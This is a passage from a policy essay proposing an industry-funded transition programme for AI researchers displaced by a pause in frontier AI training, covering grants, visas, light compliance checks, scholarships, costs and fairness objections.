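The ISTC's grants ran for a year or two. Short grants make it easy to drop weak projects, but people have to look for their next job while still doing the research. Two-year terms, with one renewal for good work, would be a reasonable starting point for AI developers. If the pause ended early, people could finish their projects or leave.

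A permanent ban on returning to capabilities research would discourage most applicants. It would also mean that when training resumed, companies couldn't benefit from having researchers who had spent two years on safety. But guaranteeing participants a job at their old company would give them a reason to protect its interests. The programme could leave them free to return once the work was legal again, without promising them a job.

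The programme would also need a way to tell when it was no longer useful. GAO found that in 2007 the Energy Department was still using targets based on a 1991 estimate of the number of weapons scientists. An AI programme should count its potential applicants every year and close places that no suitable applicant wanted.

### Visas

Foreign developers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The simplest way to avoid this limit would be a temporary work permit that isn't tied to any employer. It would let them take any job except banned AI research until some months after the pause ended.

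The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 is a partial precedent. It allowed the United States to give up to 750 visas to scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for granting asylum to people who report violations of their proposed treaty. A transition programme would need a higher limit, because even if only a fifth of 5,000 developers needed a permit, it would have to issue 1,000.

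Export rules could cause trouble even for people who were allowed to stay. American organisations need a licence to share controlled technology with foreign nationals, including those working in the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might use this rule to contain restricted AI research. If they did, the programme would need to get licences for its foreign members in advance, or it could end up paying people it had to bar from its laboratories.

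### Checking compliance without heavy surveillance

MIRI's draft would allow inspectors to interview former researchers, track their employment and be stationed in some organisations. Applying all these measures to everyone in a transition programme would drive away many of the people it was meant to attract.

Under a lighter system, members would declare their jobs and paid advisory work once a year, and the programme would compare a sample of the declarations with tax records. The programme would keep logs of its own chips but would not read private messages. A developer who left for an ordinary software job would have no reporting duties beyond those in the law. Governments would learn more about large training runs by monitoring data centres than by monitoring people.

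This system would miss a researcher who quietly advised a friend abroad, and heavier surveillance would probably miss many such cases too. The National Research Council accepted that the ISTC could not by itself prevent determined espionage, since people can pass on information while travelling or over the internet. It thought reducing scientists' incentives to sell their knowledge was a more realistic aim.

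Checking projects would not take many people. If 1,000 researchers worked in teams of five, there would be 200 projects. The ISTC's managers handled about 16 projects each. At half that load, the AI programme would need 25 managers.

Coworkers are often the first to notice when someone breaks the rules. MIRI's draft would protect people who report violations from dismissal and from losing their visas, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from speaking. Scher and colleagues also consider paying people who report, but warn that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. A programme could adopt the protections without the payments, since payments might also make its members suspicious of one another.

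### Students who have not yet entered the field

Students have no salary to replace, but some will have spent years preparing for work that a pause would stop. If nobody offers them an alternative, they may replace departing researchers at companies that are still hiring.

The best offer is probably early information about which subjects remain legal, along with paid doctoral places in safety research, computer security and chip monitoring. As an invented example, a thousand places at $80,000 each would cost $80 million a year. Applicants shouldn't need to show that they had a job offer from an AI company, because that requirement would encourage people to seek one.

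Scholarship money should go to universities or directly to students. Some weapons institutes in the Energy Department's programme used American funds to attract young scientists, and a paused company that controlled the scholarships could likewise use them to build up its research staff for when training resumed.

### Who would run it and who would pay

A company could start a programme for its own staff within days, but would have a conflict of interest. Philanthropists would be more independent but probably couldn't afford a large programme. The AI Safety Fund had just over $10 million, which would support about 20 people for a year at $500,000 each.

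Governments have enough money to fund a transition programme, but they can withdraw their support. In 1998 the US Energy Department began trying to create jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities, but the scheme ended in 2006 because the two countries did not renew the agreement behind it, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

An independent fund, set up by law and paid for mainly by AI companies, would avoid some of these problems. The government would decide who qualified and issue the visas, while a board of outside scientists would choose the projects. Companies would have to pay in before a pause, while they still had money coming in, and could not take the money back if they disliked the fund's decisions. The fund should pay people directly, as the ISTC did, so that no employer could take a share.

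A compulsory contribution would also stop a company from saving money by leaving the cost to its rivals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a similar argument about workers who lose their jobs to AI in other industries. It encourages companies to retrain their staff, but says voluntary action cannot replace a government response that holds every company to the same standard.

### What it would cost

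The budget below uses the earlier head-counts for the critical few hundred, the leading companies' technical staff and the people who attend the top AI conferences. **Both levels of pay are assumptions.** The lower is a salary of $350,000. The higher adds $1.5 million in cash, equal to OpenAI's average stock award in 2025. Computing, supervision and administration add $150,000 per person, which brings the totals to $500,000 and $2 million each.

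| People | Yearly cost, salary only | Yearly cost, salary and stock | Share of $720 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | $250 million | $1 billion | 0.03–0.14% |
| 5,000 | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | 0.35–1.4% |
| 70,000 | $35 billion | $140 billion | 4.9–19% |

The last column compares these costs with the capital spending that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect in 2026. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the total at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion of this and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists $195 billion to $205 billion for Google and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta.

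Supporting 5,000 people for a year would therefore cost as much as the four companies invest in one to five days. The figures for 70,000 are far too high as a forecast, because many conference-goers are academics or students whom a pause would not put out of work, and most have never earned close to $1.85 million a year.

The comparison shows that the programme would be small beside the industry, but the companies might not find it easy to pay for during a pause. They invest because they expect AI to earn money, and would probably invest much less if they had to stop improving it. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was already minus $42.4 billion over the past year. The four companies also don't include OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ many of the people concerned.

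This is a strong reason to collect the money early. A 1% levy on the four companies' capital spending in 2026 would raise $7.2 billion, enough to support 5,000 people at the lower level for nearly three years.

Most of the 5,000 would not need a full place. If 1,000 joined projects at $500,000 per person and the other 4,000 each received $150,000 in wage insurance, the yearly cost would fall from $2.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

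### Whether AI developers deserve the money

The most obvious objection to such a programme is that it would give public money to rich people while other workers lost their jobs with much less help. The Super Collider's staff received about $30,000 each. It would be hard to explain to an unemployed programmer why a former Anthropic engineer with $10 million in shares should receive $350,000 a year, especially if the engineer's work had helped put the programmer out of a job. The ISTC's grants were easier to justify because they were small and went to poor scientists.

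Supporters can reply that the programme is meant to reduce a danger, and that governments often pay for security without asking who most deserves the money. That justifies giving useful work to people with dangerous skills, but not paying millionaires to stay at home. The complaint is decisive against using taxes to replace lost equity, but much weaker against an industry-funded programme with a salary cap. The fund could also refuse salaries to people who had already sold more than, say, $5 million of shares, since money probably would not be what persuaded them to join, and still offer them a team and access to chips.

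The programme should also cover support staff. A recruiter or data worker who lost a job in the pause would have fewer savings than a developer and would usually find it harder to match their old pay. The fund could offer them the same wage insurance for a limited time.

Another complaint is that the programme would reward people for having done risky work. It would offer well-paid new jobs to researchers who had joined AI companies and nothing to those who had refused on principle. The unfairness would be most obvious in safety research, where someone with ten years' experience might earn $150,000 and supervise a newcomer on $350,000. The programme should therefore use one pay scale for everyone on its projects. If 400 experienced researchers each needed a rise of $200,000, this would add $80 million a year to the programme's cost.

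Payments could also encourage people to enter the field, but a capped salary would do little to attract them. People who join OpenAI already expect to earn far more than $350,000, so a small chance of later receiving that amount from a fund would hardly change their decision. A buyout that replaced their equity would be much more tempting.

Most skilled developers would probably find good jobs without any help, which is a good argument for a small programme. It need not offer a fellowship to a developer who is happy to write software for a bank, for example.

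If placement is left to the job market, displaced developers could end up at a bank or at a foreign laboratory that is still building more powerful models. Safety research also pays little unless a company or a donor wants it. The 500 competitive places would be worth funding even if every applicant could find another job, because they are meant to influence which job the most capable people choose.

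Developers' job prospects may also get worse. Some people in online debates suggest starting a pause when a company has an automated AI researcher, because its human researchers would then face redundancy and might be glad to move into safety work. They would probably be easier to persuade then, but waiting that long would mean first building the kind of system that many supporters of a pause most want to prevent.

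### Three kinds of pause

**A short pause by one company** does not need a public fund. The company should keep paying salaries, let shares continue to vest and give each employee another project for a few weeks or months. Extra shares for employees who stay until the pause ends might be worth the cost if they would otherwise join rivals.

Such pauses could become frequent. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer stop certain work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, and notify other developers, who would then pause related work too. Staff at several companies might therefore have to change projects at short notice, perhaps more than once a year. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a company could gradually absorb these staff into safety work if safety already made up a large part of what it did, but doubts that this would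 work if the safety effort was tiny. The commenter thinks it would be reasonable for safety to take up half or more of a company's resources as the danger grew. Most leading companies probably have far too few safety staff today to absorb the others in this way.

Under **a national pause**, the fund would compete mainly with foreign employers for developers. Visas would matter most, because a developer who had to leave the country could take their skills to a laboratory that was still developing AI. The fund should offer its fellowships first to the few hundred people who would be hardest to replace. It should also publish its terms before the law took effect, so that people deciding about foreign offers would know what they could get at home.

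Some developers could continue a version of their old work under a slowdown. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project discusses a system that would reward companies for lowering the risk from their models. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, and capabilities researchers would be well qualified to develop them. The AI Futures Project warns that such a system depends on subjective judgements of risk, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it. It also recommends moving from national to international pacing as early as feasible. A national fund should therefore be able to transfer its projects to an international one without making everyone reapply.

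**A long international halt** would require the fund to offer careers instead of temporary fellowships, since few 27-year-olds would want to live on renewable grants until they were 50. Some displaced researchers could become inspectors, and others could work on specialised AI or take permanent university posts. China would need its own programme on comparable terms, because an agreement would be fragile if displaced researchers in one of the two leading countries had much more reason to break it than those in the other.

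The fund should shrink as people find permanent work. If it began with 5,000 places and closed 500 each year, it would cost $13.75 billion over ten years at the lower level of pay, compared with $25 billion if all the places stayed open. By the end of the ten years, the money would be better spent training new safety researchers than supporting people whose knowledge of frontier models was ten years old.
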